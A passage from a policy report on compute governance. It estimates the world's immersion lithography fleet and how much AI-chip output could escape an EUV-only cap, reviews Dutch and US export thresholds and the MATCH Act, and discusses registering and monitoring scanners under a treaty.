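The extra cost, $0.3–1.8 billion a year, is the subsidy needed to match the cost of chips made with EUV. It excludes memory and packaging, which a producer with EUV also has to pay for. Any government that considered AI chips a matter of national security could afford this subsidy. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues estimate that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024 alone. China already supports its chip industry through a series of state investment funds, and the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, expects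 generous support to continue. However, the institute doubts that making 3nm chips without EUV would be practical, because yields would probably be even lower.

In the last row, capacity is a bigger obstacle than money. Making a million chips would take 70,000 wafer starts a month, more than the 60,000 that Patel, Kourabi and colleagues forecast for all of SMIC's advanced processes in 2026. A subsidy can pay for wasted wafers, but the fab still needs the scanner time to print them. Switching off faulty cores would help far more than a subsidy. Under the earlier assumption that 30% of the chip has no spare parts, each wafer would supply about 20 usable chips even at 0.50 defects per cm², and a million chips would take only 4,300 wafer starts a month.

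## How much AI computing power could the immersion fleet produce?

The world has roughly 1,500 immersion scanners, and about 350 of them are in China. Making the AI chips Huawei plans to produce in 2026 would take only two to four of those scanners, so something other than the number of scanners is limiting China's production of AI chips.

If a cap covered only EUV, the AI chips made without EUV each year might have as much computing power as half a million to 25 million H100s. (The H100 is a 2022 NVIDIA AI processor that TSMC makes with EUV.) The low figure applies if Huawei meets its 2026 target and goes no further. The high figure applies if SMIC gives all its advanced capacity to AI chips and TSMC goes back to making 7nm chips in volume without EUV.

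### Counting the world's immersion scanners

Nobody publishes a list of the world's immersion scanners, so the total has to be estimated from sales. ASML had shipped more than 160 by February 2010 (ASML, 2010). Counterpoint Research counts 81 sold in 2021, the American Enterprise Institute counts 129 in 2024, and ASML shipped 131 in 2025. The table uses assumptions for the missing years.

| Period | ASML immersion scanners | Basis |
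|---|---|---|
| To early 2010 | 160 | announced total |
| Rest of 2010 to 2020 | 660–880 | assumes 60–80 a year |
| 2021 | 81 | reported |
| 2022–2023 | 160–260 | assumes 80–130 a year |
| 2024 | 129 | reported |
| 2025 | 131 | reported |
| Total | about 1,320–1,640 | |

Nikon, a Japanese company that also makes immersion scanners, adds between a few dozen and nearly 200 machines to the total. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* gives Nikon 1.3% of the immersion market in 2024, which would be about two machines that year. The American Enterprise Institute's figure leaves 10% for ASML's rivals. If Nikon's share over the whole period was closer to that, the world total could reach 1,800. Some of the oldest machines are presumably no longer in use, so 1,500 is a reasonable round number.

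The EUV fleet is much smaller. ASML had shipped 190 EUV scanners by early 2023, and its *Financial performance* lists 44 more in 2024 and 48 in 2025. If we assume 45 for 2023, the total is about 330, so there are four or five immersion scanners for every EUV scanner.

Figures for "DUV" machines are a poor guide to the immersion fleet because they include dry scanners. ASML's DUV sales fell from 374 machines in 2024 to 279 in 2025 entirely because it sold fewer dry machines, while its immersion sales rose slightly.

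### Where the scanners are

The published figures for China can be reconciled. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, says China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. This almost certainly means immersion scanners, since ASML sold 374 DUV machines of all types in 2024 alone and China accounted for 41% of its system sales that year. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that Chinese companies bought close to 90 immersion scanners in 2024, or 70% of ASML's total, which leaves about 90 for 2021 to 2023.

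*Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026) gives the largest figure, an estimated 350 immersion scanners in operation in China, worth more than $25 billion. That is about $71 million per scanner, which fits the usual price of $55–80 million. The writer is a pseudonymous lithography engineer with 30 years in the industry.

Sales since 2024 account for most of the difference between 180 and 350. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, China's share of ASML's system sales fell from 41% in 2024 to 33% in 2025 and 20% in 2026. ASML's total sales were growing, so Chinese spending fell more slowly than its share. If purchases of immersion scanners fell at the same rate as spending, China bought about 80 in 2025 and will have bought about 65 in 2026.

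| Period | Chinese purchases of immersion scanners |
|---|---|
| 2021–2023 | about 90 |
| 2024 | about 90 |
| 2025 | about 80 |
| 2026 | about 65 |
| Total | about 325 |

A fleet of 350 would then include only 25 scanners from before 2021. That seems too few, because SemiAnalysis counted more than a hundred DUV machines at SMIC alone in early 2023, although some were dry. Either the American Enterprise Institute's estimate for 2024 is too high or the true fleet is somewhat larger than 350. A treaty body that used 350 as its baseline could miss dozens of machines.

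A worldwide cap would also have to deal with the roughly 1,150 immersion scanners outside China. ASML's 2021 system sales give a rough guide to where they are. Counterpoint Research put Taiwan's share of those sales at 44% by value, South Korea's at 35%, China's at 16%, the United States' at 5% and Japan's at 1%. Dividing the 1,150 scanners in the same proportions, excluding China, gives about 600 in Taiwan, 470 in South Korea, 70 in the United States and 15 in Japan.

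The figures for Taiwan and South Korea are probably too high, because the 2021 sales include expensive EUV scanners and most of those went there. The American figure is probably too low, because Intel ran its whole 10nm process on immersion scanners and one year's purchases are a poor guide to the machines it bought earlier. The split also leaves out Europe. But it is fairly safe to conclude that Taiwan and South Korea each have at least as many immersion scanners as China, and that the companies running them have far more experience with them.

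### New scanners from ASML

The fleet is about to grow faster. ASML (2026) put its 2026 capacity at around 130 immersion scanners and around 65 standard EUV scanners. It planned to raise both by 30% in 2027 and was studying another 30% increase for 2028.

| Year | Immersion scanners | Standard EUV scanners |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 130 | 65 |
| 2027 | about 170 | about 85 |
| 2028, if ASML goes ahead | about 220 | about 110 |

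These are limits on what ASML can build, but customers seem likely to buy everything it makes. Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that ASML no longer expects its planned output to meet demand in either year and is looking for ways to expand beyond the second 30%. Some customers have asked about orders for 2029 and 2030. If the plans hold, the world will have about 2,000 immersion scanners by the end of 2028. ASML also sells upgrades that make existing machines faster.

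In each of these years, ASML would build two immersion scanners for every EUV scanner. The best estimate of the substitution ratio at 7nm is also two. A year's new immersion scanners could therefore replace a year's new EUV scanners on the finest layers of 7nm-class chips, if buyers used the immersion scanners for nothing else.

Chipmakers also need immersion scanners for products other than AI processors, and a cap on EUV scanners would increase that need. Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough* reports that memory makers are replacing multipatterning with single EUV exposures because it is cheaper. If a cap stopped them from buying more EUV scanners, they would again need immersion scanners for the layers they would have exposed with EUV, and would compete for them with anyone trying to make AI processors.

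### Scanners built in China

Until 2026, ASML and Nikon made every immersion scanner in large-scale use. In July 2026, The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reported that the state-owned Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group was making a Chinese alternative. The reported plan is for about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. A day later, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had delivered its first five.

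The machines are for SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT, which will test them on production lines before relying on them for output. Tom's Hardware reports that some critical parts come from Japan and that supplier delays have limited production to five machines this year. Aishengna has not published its scanner's speed or overlay. An earlier prototype from Yuliangsheng, a start-up whose engineers Aishengna hired, drew comparisons with ASML's NXT:1950i, which first shipped in 2009. ASML designed that machine for double patterning of features as small as 22 nm, so the Chinese design may be able to print fine enough lines. Its accuracy, speed and reliability over thousands of wafers are much more doubtful.

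AI Futures Project expects Chinese immersion scanners to be making 7nm chips on a large commercial scale in the mid-2030s. It estimates this in two ways from how long the same progress took elsewhere. One method follows the whole industry, with the scanner maker SMEE representing China. The other matches a Chinese prototype from 2025 to ASML's machines of 2007 and assumes the same rate of progress from there.

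| Method | Chinese starting point | Time taken elsewhere | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry, early date | SMEE's founding, 2002 | 30 years, from the first DUV research machine (1988) to TSMC's 7nm process (2018) | 2032 |
| Industry, late date | SMEE's first DUV machine, 2011 | 27 years, from ASML's first DUV machine (1991) to TSMC's 7nm process | 2038 |
| Product, early date | prototype, 2025 | 8 years, from ASML's 2007 machines to the NXT:1980Di (2015) | 2033 |
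| Product, late date | prototype, 2025 | 11 years, from ASML's 2007 machines to TSMC's 7nm process | 2036 |

The two methods give similar midpoints, one at 2035 and the other between 2034 and 2035. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because both methods rely on the history of one successful company, and three of the four dates use the same endpoint, TSMC's 7nm process. The product method also depends on a comparison with 2007 that nobody outside the Chinese project can check.

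AI Futures Project lists reasons why China might go faster. Chinese engineers know which approaches worked for ASML, can hire its former staff and can take its machines apart. They also have heavy state funding and increasingly capable AI to help with software and simulation. But Chinese chipmakers have been reluctant to use domestic scanners while they can still get better ones from ASML, which limits the production data that domestic scanner makers need to improve their machines. A new rule may reduce this obstacle. Tom's Hardware reports that since the end of 2025, Chinese fabs adding capacity have had to buy at least half the equipment for it from domestic suppliers.

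Opinions outside the group differ in both directions. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV scanners by 2030. @lithos_graphein rejects such dates, arguing that even Nikon, whose immersion scanners are as good as ASML's, can't get them into advanced fabs. That argument assumes chipmakers can choose ASML, so it would be much weaker if an agreement or export ban cut off the supply of ASML's scanners.

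The July reports don't refute the forecast, since five machines in testing are far from large-scale use at 7nm. But Chinese scanners could increase the leak from a cap well before they can make 7nm chips, because a domestic machine that takes over 28nm work frees an ASML machine for more advanced chips. Twenty-five such machines by the end of 2027 would be 7% of the Chinese fleet, but several times the number now needed to make Huawei's AI chips.

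### From scanners to wafers

If a 7nm-class wafer needs 90 immersion exposures, one scanner can process about 1,270 to 2,120 wafers a month at the speeds and uptimes given earlier. The 90 exposures include those for ordinary layers as well as those that replace EUV, so this calculation doesn't need the substitution ratio.

SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2023 that SMIC's existing DUV machines could support well over 100,000 7nm wafers a month. That output would take 47 to 79 immersion scanners. SMIC had more than a hundred DUV machines of all kinds, so it could have had enough immersion scanners, but it would have had to stop using them for almost everything else.

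The American Enterprise Institute's estimate is less convincing. The institute says the 90 or so scanners that China bought in 2024 could sustain "several million" 7nm-class wafer starts, presumably per year. But at 90 exposures a wafer, its own theoretical maximum of 2.4 million passes per machine yields only 2.4 million wafers, and more realistic speeds yield 1.4 to 2.3 million. Even that would equal or exceed the output of TSMC's 7nm process when it was running at more than 100,000 wafers a month.

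China's 350 scanners could together process 445,000 to 742,000 wafers a month. This supports another claim by SemiAnalysis, that China could far exceed TSMC's 7nm capacity if SMIC took over the DUV machines of every other Chinese chipmaker. Some of these scanners could be older models, because only 36 of the 90 exposures replace EUV, and an older, less accurate machine could print many of the others.

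Actual production is far below this. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues forecast 60,000 wafer starts a month for all of SMIC's advanced processes in 2026, which would occupy 28 to 47 scanners, or about a tenth of the Chinese fleet. AI chips account for only a small part of those wafers.

### Why Huawei makes so few AI chips

The American Enterprise Institute cites reported shipments of 800,000 Ascend-class AI processors in 2025 and a target of 1.6 million dies (single pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) for 2026. Most of the 2025 processors contained dies from TSMC, so SMIC's contribution that year was much smaller.

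The target is also less ambitious than it sounds. If all 1.6 million dies went into two-die processors like the Ascend 910C, Huawei would have 800,000 processors, as many as it shipped in 2025. It would have replaced TSMC's dies with SMIC's without increasing its output.

A wafer has room for about 65 dies of 8 cm², and at the reported Ascend yield of nearly 40%, about 26 would be usable. Making 1.6 million usable dies a year would take about 5,100 wafers a month, which would require two to four scanners. If the yield fell back to 20%, it would require five to eight. Low yield can't by itself explain why a country with 350 immersion scanners makes so few dies.

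Most of the scanners are doing other work, and a fab that dropped that work to make AI processors would lose customers and income. Even SMIC's advanced lines mostly make phone processors. A government could order fabs to switch, but some scanners would be hard to spare even if AI were its only priority. CXMT depends on immersion scanners to make memory, and AI processors need large amounts of high-bandwidth memory. Using CXMT's scanners to make more processors would leave those processors short of memory.

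Memory may already be the tightest limit on production. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues named high-bandwidth memory as the bottleneck for Ascend production in 2025. The American Enterprise Institute lists memory, processor fabrication and packaging as China's three bottlenecks, and considers fabrication the most important and the hardest to overcome. Both can be right if memory limits output now and the supply of working processor dies would limit it at a much larger scale. Packaging, which joins the processor to its memory, has to grow along with both.

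An advanced line also needs deposition, etching and measuring machines, and engineers who can make them work together. This helps explain why SMIC's 7nm capacity is scarce, with 15 Chinese chip designers competing for it, even though China has hundreds of suitable scanners, mostly in fabs that lack the rest of the line. China is better placed to supply these other machines than scanners. According to Tom's Hardware, domestic companies supplied more than 40% of etching and deposition equipment by 2025, compared with 25% for measuring and 18% for lithography.

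None of these limits is permanent. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) considers a strategy in which foundries like SMIC double their wafer capacity and Huawei uses advanced packaging to join smaller dies. Doubling the forecast 60,000 wafers a month to 120,000 would take a total of 56 to 94 scanners, well within China's current fleet.

### Computing power per wafer and per watt

A wafer of 7nm-class chips provides much less computing power than a wafer of leading-edge chips. The table compares three NVIDIA processors, using the company's published figures for 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training AI models. TSMC made the A100 without EUV and uses EUV for the other two. A teraflop per second is a trillion calculations a second.

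| Processor | Process | Teraflops per second | Power | Teraflops per second per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 7nm | 312 | 400 W | 0.8 |
| H100 (2022) | 5nm-class | 989 | 700 W | 1.4 |
| B200 (2024), two dies | 5nm-class | 2,250 | 1,000 W | 2.25 |

The H100 is about the same size as the A100 but 3.2 times as powerful. If a wafer has room for 65 of either chip, and 85% of the H100s are usable but only 40% of A100s made by SMIC are, the H100 wafer provides nearly seven times as much computing power. If TSMC made both chips, its better yields would reduce the ratio to about 3.4.

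Only part of the H100's advantage over the A100 comes from EUV. The H100 has about 1.5 times as many transistors. The rest of its advantage comes from higher clock speeds, higher power and a better design, and designers could apply some of those improvements to a 7nm chip. Comparing the two chips therefore exaggerates what a country loses by doing without EUV at this level.

The newest AI processors, however, use TSMC's 3nm and 2nm processes, which no one has matched using immersion scanners without EUV. They also gain speed from 4-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, which many AI models can now use for much of their work. For those models, a new processor may be ten or more times as fast as an A100.

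The difference per watt matters because a data centre has a limited supply of electricity. Matching one H100, which uses 700 watts, takes 3.2 A100s using nearly 1,270 watts. An A100 needs almost three times as much power as a B200 for the same work. A country with plenty of cheap electricity can accept this extra power use more easily than a shortage of chips.

### How much would escape the cap?

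The estimates below convert three levels of production into H100 equivalents. They assume that every chip made without EUV is 8 cm² and as powerful as an A100. They use a yield of 40% for SMIC and 79% for TSMC. The TSMC figure follows from a defect density of 0.10 per cm² if TSMC sells chips with faulty blocks switched off.

| Production without EUV | Wafers a month | Immersion scanners | AI chips a year | Equivalent in H100s |
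|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's 2026 target | 5,100 | 2–4 | 1.6 million | 0.5 million |
| All of SMIC's forecast advanced capacity | 60,000 | 28–47 | 19 million | 6 million |
| TSMC's former 7nm output | 100,000 | 47–79 | 61 million | 19 million |

The low estimate is Huawei's target, which is probably too low under a cap because scarcer AI chips would sell at higher prices. The high estimate is the sum of SMIC's and TSMC's production, about 80 million chips a year with the combined computing power of 25 million H100s.

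The high estimate would need at most 126 immersion scanners, less than a tenth of the world's fleet. More scanners could make more chips, but the other parts would probably run out first. Each of the 80 million A100s would need several stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and at 400 watts per chip they would draw 32 gigawatts in total. H100s with the same total computing power would draw about 18 gigawatts.

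Whether this is a large leak depends on how tight the cap is. An EUV scanner running near its rated speed makes about 1.8 million exposures a year. If a 5nm-class wafer needs 14 EUV exposures, that is enough for 128,000 wafers, or about seven million usable H100s. The high estimate equals the output of about four EUV scanners running at that speed, or about 20 running at the much slower average rate of 2022.

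A cap that froze the EUV fleet at 330 machines would therefore lose only 1–6% of its effect, even under the high estimate. But it would not limit AI chip production much, because the owners could move EUV scanners from phone processors to AI chips. To limit production by counting EUV scanners alone, the parties would have to leave only a handful of them for making AI chips. A small part of the immersion fleet could then produce as much AI computing power as the cap allowed.

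## Where have export controls drawn the line between scanners, and has it held?

A small part of the immersion fleet could undo a tight EUV cap, so an agreement that covered immersion scanners would have to define which ones count. American and Dutch export controls already define this, mainly by overlay. For the first year of the Dutch rules, that definition left out the model TSMC had used to make 7nm chips in volume.

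### The thresholds

The Netherlands has blocked sales of EUV scanners to China since 2019. In January 2023 it reportedly reached an informal agreement with the United States and Japan to restrict some DUV machines as well, according to the American Enterprise Institute. The three governments have not published that agreement, but each has published its own rules.

The Dutch text, the Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), took effect on 1 September 2023. (The Staatscourant is the Dutch government gazette.) It requires an export licence for any scanner with a wavelength below 193 nm, which in practice means EUV. A scanner with a longer wavelength, or one of exactly 193 nm, needs a licence only if it meets two conditions:

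- It can print features of 45 nm or smaller, calculated from the Rayleigh criterion with a k1 of 0.25.
- Its overlay is 1.50 nm or less when the same machine prints both patterns.

The 45 nm condition covers immersion scanners, whose limit is about 36 nm, but not dry ones:

*0.25 × 193 ÷ 0.93 = 51.9 nm*

A dry scanner therefore needs no licence, however accurate it is. Among immersion scanners, overlay decides.

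A year later, the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024) added scanners with an overlay above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm. Neither rule names a model, but ASML said the first covers the NXT:2000i and its successors, and the extension covers the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. ASML's account fits the overlay figures published for two of its scanners.

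| Scanner | Overlay | Dutch licence required |
|---|---|---|
| NXT:2000i and later | 1.5 nm (NXT:2100i) | since 1 September 2023 |
| NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i | 1.6 nm (NXT:1980Di) | since 7 September 2024 |
| Less accurate immersion scanners | above 2.40 nm | no |
| Dry scanners | any | no |

The American rule on chipmaking equipment, published in the Federal Register (2023) that October, used the same two overlay figures. A second rule, in the Federal Register (2024), revised the list of restricted equipment and required compliance by 31 December 2024.

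Both countries also consider who the buyer is. A Dutch exporter has to name the end user, and customs officers can ask for the sales contract and a statement of what the machine is for. The government can attach conditions to a licence or withdraw it. The government expected about 20 applications a year under the first rule and five more under the extension, few enough to judge one by one.

*The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports that the controls together block sales of the best immersion scanners to all of China, but block sales of lesser ones only to particular companies. Most Chinese chipmakers can still buy the lesser scanners.

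### How the line leaked

The 1.50 nm threshold had little to do with whether a scanner could make 7nm-class chips. The NXT:1980Di had an overlay of 1.6 nm, just above the threshold, yet ASML had designed the machine for 7nm and 5nm production, and TSMC had made its 7nm chips on the same series. Multipatterning is easier at 1.5 nm than at 1.6 nm, but not by enough to separate one generation of chips from the next.

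Chinese companies stockpiled equipment between the first American controls of 2022 and the Dutch extension, a gap the American Enterprise Institute puts at about two years. CNAS reports that Chinese firms bought $38 billion of equipment from the five largest allied suppliers in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. That figure covers every kind of chipmaking equipment, so it is a better measure of overall buying than of scanner purchases.

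Rules that restrict only certain buyers don't fully work because one company can pass its scanners to another. CNAS notes that a restricted company can keep using scanners it bought before the controls, or illegally obtain scanners from an unrestricted company. Companies can also transfer know-how to a firm that already has scanners. Hua Hong, for example, could use the processes it is licensing from SMIC to make advanced chips on scanners it bought for making ordinary chips.

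Owners can also improve a scanner after it arrives. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese fabs had raised their output of AI chips by upgrading older ASML machines with parts bought elsewhere. The 2024 American rule restricted software that could unlock DUV machines for multipatterning, but the American Enterprise Institute believes Chinese engineers have kept developing their own tools for this. It is unclear how much accuracy the upgrades add. Even a small gain could carry a machine across a threshold, and an export licence records only the machine's condition when it left the factory.

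A fab can get better overlay from a scanner without changing the machine. The newsletter ChinaTalk explains that engineers can measure the printed pattern before etching it and, if the error is too large, strip the light-sensitive film, coat the wafer again and print it with corrections. Taking more measurements before printing also helps. Both take up scanner time and require measuring machines that cost tens of millions of dollars, so a commercial fab does as little of this as possible, though a state-funded fab might do more.

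Whether a scanner is covered also depends on how overlay is defined. The Dutch extension uses the figure for one machine printing both patterns, so it covers the NXT:1980Di. The scanner's figure for two different machines is 2.5 nm, so it would not have been covered if officials had applied the same 2.40 nm limit to that figure.

### Models, measurements or all immersion

An agreement could define the scanners it covers in three main ways.

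| Basis | What inspectors check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Model | name and serial number | new models and upgraded old ones |
| Measured performance | overlay, numerical aperture, wavelength | disputes over measurement; later upgrades |
| All immersion | whether the machine uses water under the lens | covers many machines that make ordinary chips |

A list of models is the easiest rule to apply, because the name is on the sales contract. But ASML regularly releases new versions, such as the NXT:1980Fi, which is 20% faster than the NXT:1980Di, and the parties would have to update the list each time. They would also have to agree on how to treat a machine whose owner had replaced its most important parts.

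The American Enterprise Institute prefers controls based on a scanner's measured performance. Regulators would set thresholds for aperture, overlay, wavelength and immersion, and apply them to every buyer in China. Officials would no longer have to guess what a buyer intended, and less capable immersion scanners would remain on sale. The institute would later extend the thresholds to important components to stop companies from importing a scanner in pieces.

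The institute criticises existing controls for relying on the type of chip and the buyer's declared purpose. This is only partly fair, since the Dutch rules already depend on a scanner's wavelength, resolution and overlay. Its proposal adds a countrywide ban but doesn't give an overlay figure. One of its examples, the 28nm scanner that SMIC was testing for 7nm work, is also a poor fit because the scanner was built in China and no export threshold would have stopped it.

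Covering all immersion scanners avoids the argument over tenths of a nanometre. Bills before the US Congress take this approach. The version introduced in the House, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, covers every immersion scanner "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". Owners can't upgrade an exempt machine past this line, because any machine that could be upgraded that far is already covered. For an agreement meant to last many years, that is a large advantage over a performance threshold. But the rule also covers hundreds of scanners that print chips for cars and appliances. That is a serious drawback if the agreement limits the number of scanners, and a minor one if owners only have to declare what they have.

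### Would dry scanners have to count too?

Even a ban on all immersion scanners might not stop 7nm production. In early 2023, SemiAnalysis raised the possibility that a dry scanner could make the 40 nm-pitch lines of TSMC's 7nm process with self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP). Printing the initial pattern would be undemanding, at a k1 of 0.385. A dry scanner could even print, at a k1 of 0.31, the 128 nm-pitch pattern from which SMIC appears to make the transistor fins on N+3.

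The calculation covers only the lines, but a working layer also needs cuts and holes. At a k1 of 0.27, about as low as immersion scanners go in production, the finest pitch a single exposure can print is 112 nm on a dry scanner and 76–80 nm on an immersion scanner. The table applies these limits to typical parts of a 7nm-class chip, using the same assumptions about cuts as before.

| Part of the chip | Immersion exposures | Dry exposures |
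|---|---|---|
| Lines at a 40 nm pitch | 1, with double patterning | 1, with quadruple patterning |
| Cuts in those lines | 1–2 | 2–4 |
| A row of holes 40 nm apart | 2 | 3 |
| Wiring at an 80 nm pitch | 1 | 2 |

A dense metal layer would therefore need three to five exposures on a dry scanner, compared with two or three on an immersion scanner. The last row may matter more. Only the lowest four metal layers of SMIC's N+3 need multipatterning with immersion, but some of the layers above them would also need it with dry scanners.

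A dry scanner would also leave less room for error in placing cuts. With lines and gaps both 20 nm wide, a cut 40 nm across leaves a margin of 10 nm on each side. A cut 52 nm across, the theoretical half-pitch limit for a dry scanner, leaves only 4 nm. Fabs can shrink an opening after printing it, or make alternate lines from different materials, but both add steps and defects. SemiAnalysis mentioned overlay as a concern but did not work out how accurate a dry scanner would have to be.

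No company is known to have sold a 7nm-class chip made entirely on dry scanners. Such a process seems possible in theory, but it would probably be slower than SMIC's and waste more chips. Using both dry and immersion scanners is more plausible. If a metal layer needs three immersion exposures, one for the lines and two for the cuts, a fab could print the lines on a dry scanner and keep the immersion scanners for the cuts. Each immersion scanner could then process 50% more of these layers. The gain would be smaller in practice, because the lines and cuts align less accurately when different machines print them.

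The same logic could extend controls to even older scanners. SemiAnalysis calculated that 248 nm machines could make the 64 nm pitch of a 14nm-class process with SAQP, and that doubling the cost of lithography would raise the price of such a wafer by only about 19%. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues counts chips as advanced from 28nm onwards, so controlling every machine able to make them would cover much of the world's older equipment. ASML sold 245 dry (non-immersion) DUV scanners in 2024, nearly twice its immersion sales. Unless someone demonstrates 7nm production on dry scanners, covering them would add a lot of work for little extra control.

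### What the MATCH Act would do

The MATCH Act would ban sales of immersion scanners and other important chipmaking equipment to China and a few other countries. Members of both parties introduced it in the House on 2 April 2026 and in the Senate on 13 April. It would give allied governments a deadline to adopt matching controls. If they missed it, the United States would claim authority over their companies' machines on the ground that they contain American parts or technology.

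Later that month the House sponsor, Michael Baumgartner, offered a softer text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026).

| | House bill as introduced | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion scanners covered | all | probably all |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Applications to export | refused | presumed refused |
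| Servicing of machines in China | refused | requires a licence |

The substitute no longer mentions immersion. It refers instead to an entry in the American control list and omits one of that entry's conditions, most likely the one on overlay. If the overlay condition is the one omitted, the substitute still covers every immersion scanner.

Both House texts would expire after five years and would exempt existing foreign-owned fabs in China. All versions define "servicing" broadly, to include repairs, software updates, training and advice by telephone.

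The House Foreign Affairs Committee has passed the MATCH Act, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports. Its supporters then tied it to the annual defence bill, which Congress normally passes. On 8 December 2026, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* reported that it might be dropped from that bill. Democratic senator Ruben Gallego considers the proposal too broad and wants changes first. If Congress can't agree on them before the end of the year, the MATCH Act will have to wait until 2027. Gallego still expects enough support for some further restrictions.

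### The arguments over the Act

Supporters of the MATCH Act want to remove the distinction between permitted and forbidden buyers. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* points to front companies and subsidiaries, and to allied firms that sell equipment that American firms may not sell. FDD Action (2026), a Washington lobbying group, believes ending servicing as well as sales could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years.

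CNAS, which called for a countrywide ban before the bill existed, answers two common objections. The first is that immersion scanners can make only second-rate AI chips. CNAS replies that China can make up for lower quality with quantity, because it is adding power stations much faster than the United States. The second is that a ban would push China to build its own scanners. CNAS replies that China has been trying to do so for more than a decade and will continue whatever Washington does, but that losing access to foreign machines would slow it down. This reply is reasonable about China's intentions but less convincing about the slowdown, because Chinese fabs have avoided domestic scanners mainly while they could get better ones from ASML.

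The Dutch government objects mostly on grounds of sovereignty. It called the bill's reach over ASML's sales to China unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Prime Minister Jetten and the trade minister, Sjoerdsma, have promised to do everything they can to stop it, and Sjoerdsma arranged talks in Washington for the second week of December. The European trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, has also argued that allies should agree on export limits together. The Netherlands itself restricts sales through its own licensing rules, which it extended in 2024 for security reasons.

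ASML has more direct reasons for concern. China provides about a fifth of its revenue, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. In early 2023 the company said it could ship every machine except EUV to China because its systems contained little American technology. SemiAnalysis disputed this, pointing out that Cymer, ASML's subsidiary in San Diego, develops the light sources for ASML's machines. The MATCH Act would end this dispute by covering foreign machines with any American content. Even CNAS, which supports the Act, expects ASML, Nikon and Tokyo Electron to lose sales while American chip and AI companies gain from weaker Chinese competition.

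### If every party accepted the limit

Export controls restrict machines that cross a border. They don't cover scanners that China builds itself, and they don't limit how Taiwan and South Korea use the scanners they own. A cap agreed by all parties would have to cover those machines too. The MATCH Act's exemption for foreign-owned fabs in China would make no sense in such an agreement, because a scanner can make the same chips whoever owns it.

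The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) gives priority to equipment that China can't make for itself. It treats Chinese production as sufficient once the equipment is as good as the market leader's and output can meet 75% of demand in the restricted countries. Beyond that point, withholding foreign machines achieves little. Under a cap, however, growing Chinese production would be a reason to cover more scanners.

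Consent would make a performance threshold more workable, since inspectors could test a scanner inside the fab instead of relying on its specifications at export. But it would also involve every owner in deciding where to set the threshold, and each would have an incentive to favour a figure that exempted its own scanners. That is another reason to cover all immersion scanners.

The Dutch objection about sovereignty would disappear if the Netherlands signed. ASML's commercial objection could grow, because a cap on the number of scanners would affect its sales everywhere, not just in China, which provides a fifth of its revenue.

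Parties to an agreement could still stockpile while they negotiated. Even at its 2026 rate of buying, China would add 27 immersion scanners during the MATCH Act's original 150 days, or 43 during the substitute's 240 days. Either would be several times as many as Huawei's planned AI chips require. An agreement could remove much of the incentive to stockpile by basing each party's limit on the number of machines it had before the talks began.

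## Could the immersion fleet be registered and monitored?

A limit based on the machines each party already owns would require a reliable list of them, and nobody publishes one for immersion scanners. The parties to an agreement would have to build that list, confirm where the machines are, detect moves and resales, and find out what the machines print. ASML already has most of the information for the list, and a few dozen inspectors could check locations. Finding out what a scanner prints is much harder, because the same model can make both 28nm and 7nm-class chips.

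### Building the list

ASML's EUV records show how complete a vendor's list can be. In April 2026 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, met ASML's leaders amid suspicions that an EUV scanner had reached China. ASML then gave officials in Washington a document stating that 314 EUV scanners were in use and 26 had been decommissioned, with none in China, according to TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China*. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, has since said that ASML knows the location and operating status of every EUV scanner, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉* (2026).

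ASML has published no such count for immersion scanners, but it probably could. Lithos Graphien, in *Lithography*, a 2024 article for ChinaTalk, writes that ASML accounts for every immersion scanner in Chinese fabs, so no company there could run one in secret. The name is a pseudonym for an engineer with decades in the industry, probably the same person as @lithos_graphein, so the two should be treated as one source. The claim is plausible, though, because ASML sells parts and service for its scanners after delivery and still supports machines it made thirty years ago.

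Toolmakers' sales records are also detailed enough to sort by customer. In its October 2025 report, *Selling the Forges of the Future*, the House Select Committee on the CCP separated sales to restricted Chinese companies from other sales and calculated how much revenue came from state-owned firms. A register would need the same records broken down by serial number.

ASML's list would cover nearly all the foreign-built scanners in China, since Fouquet says the company has held close to 100% of the Chinese market for almost 30 years. Nikon would have to supply a second, much shorter list. Owners would then declare their scanners, and the treaty body would compare these declarations with the vendors' lists. A scanner on ASML's list that no owner declares may have been scrapped, sold or hidden.

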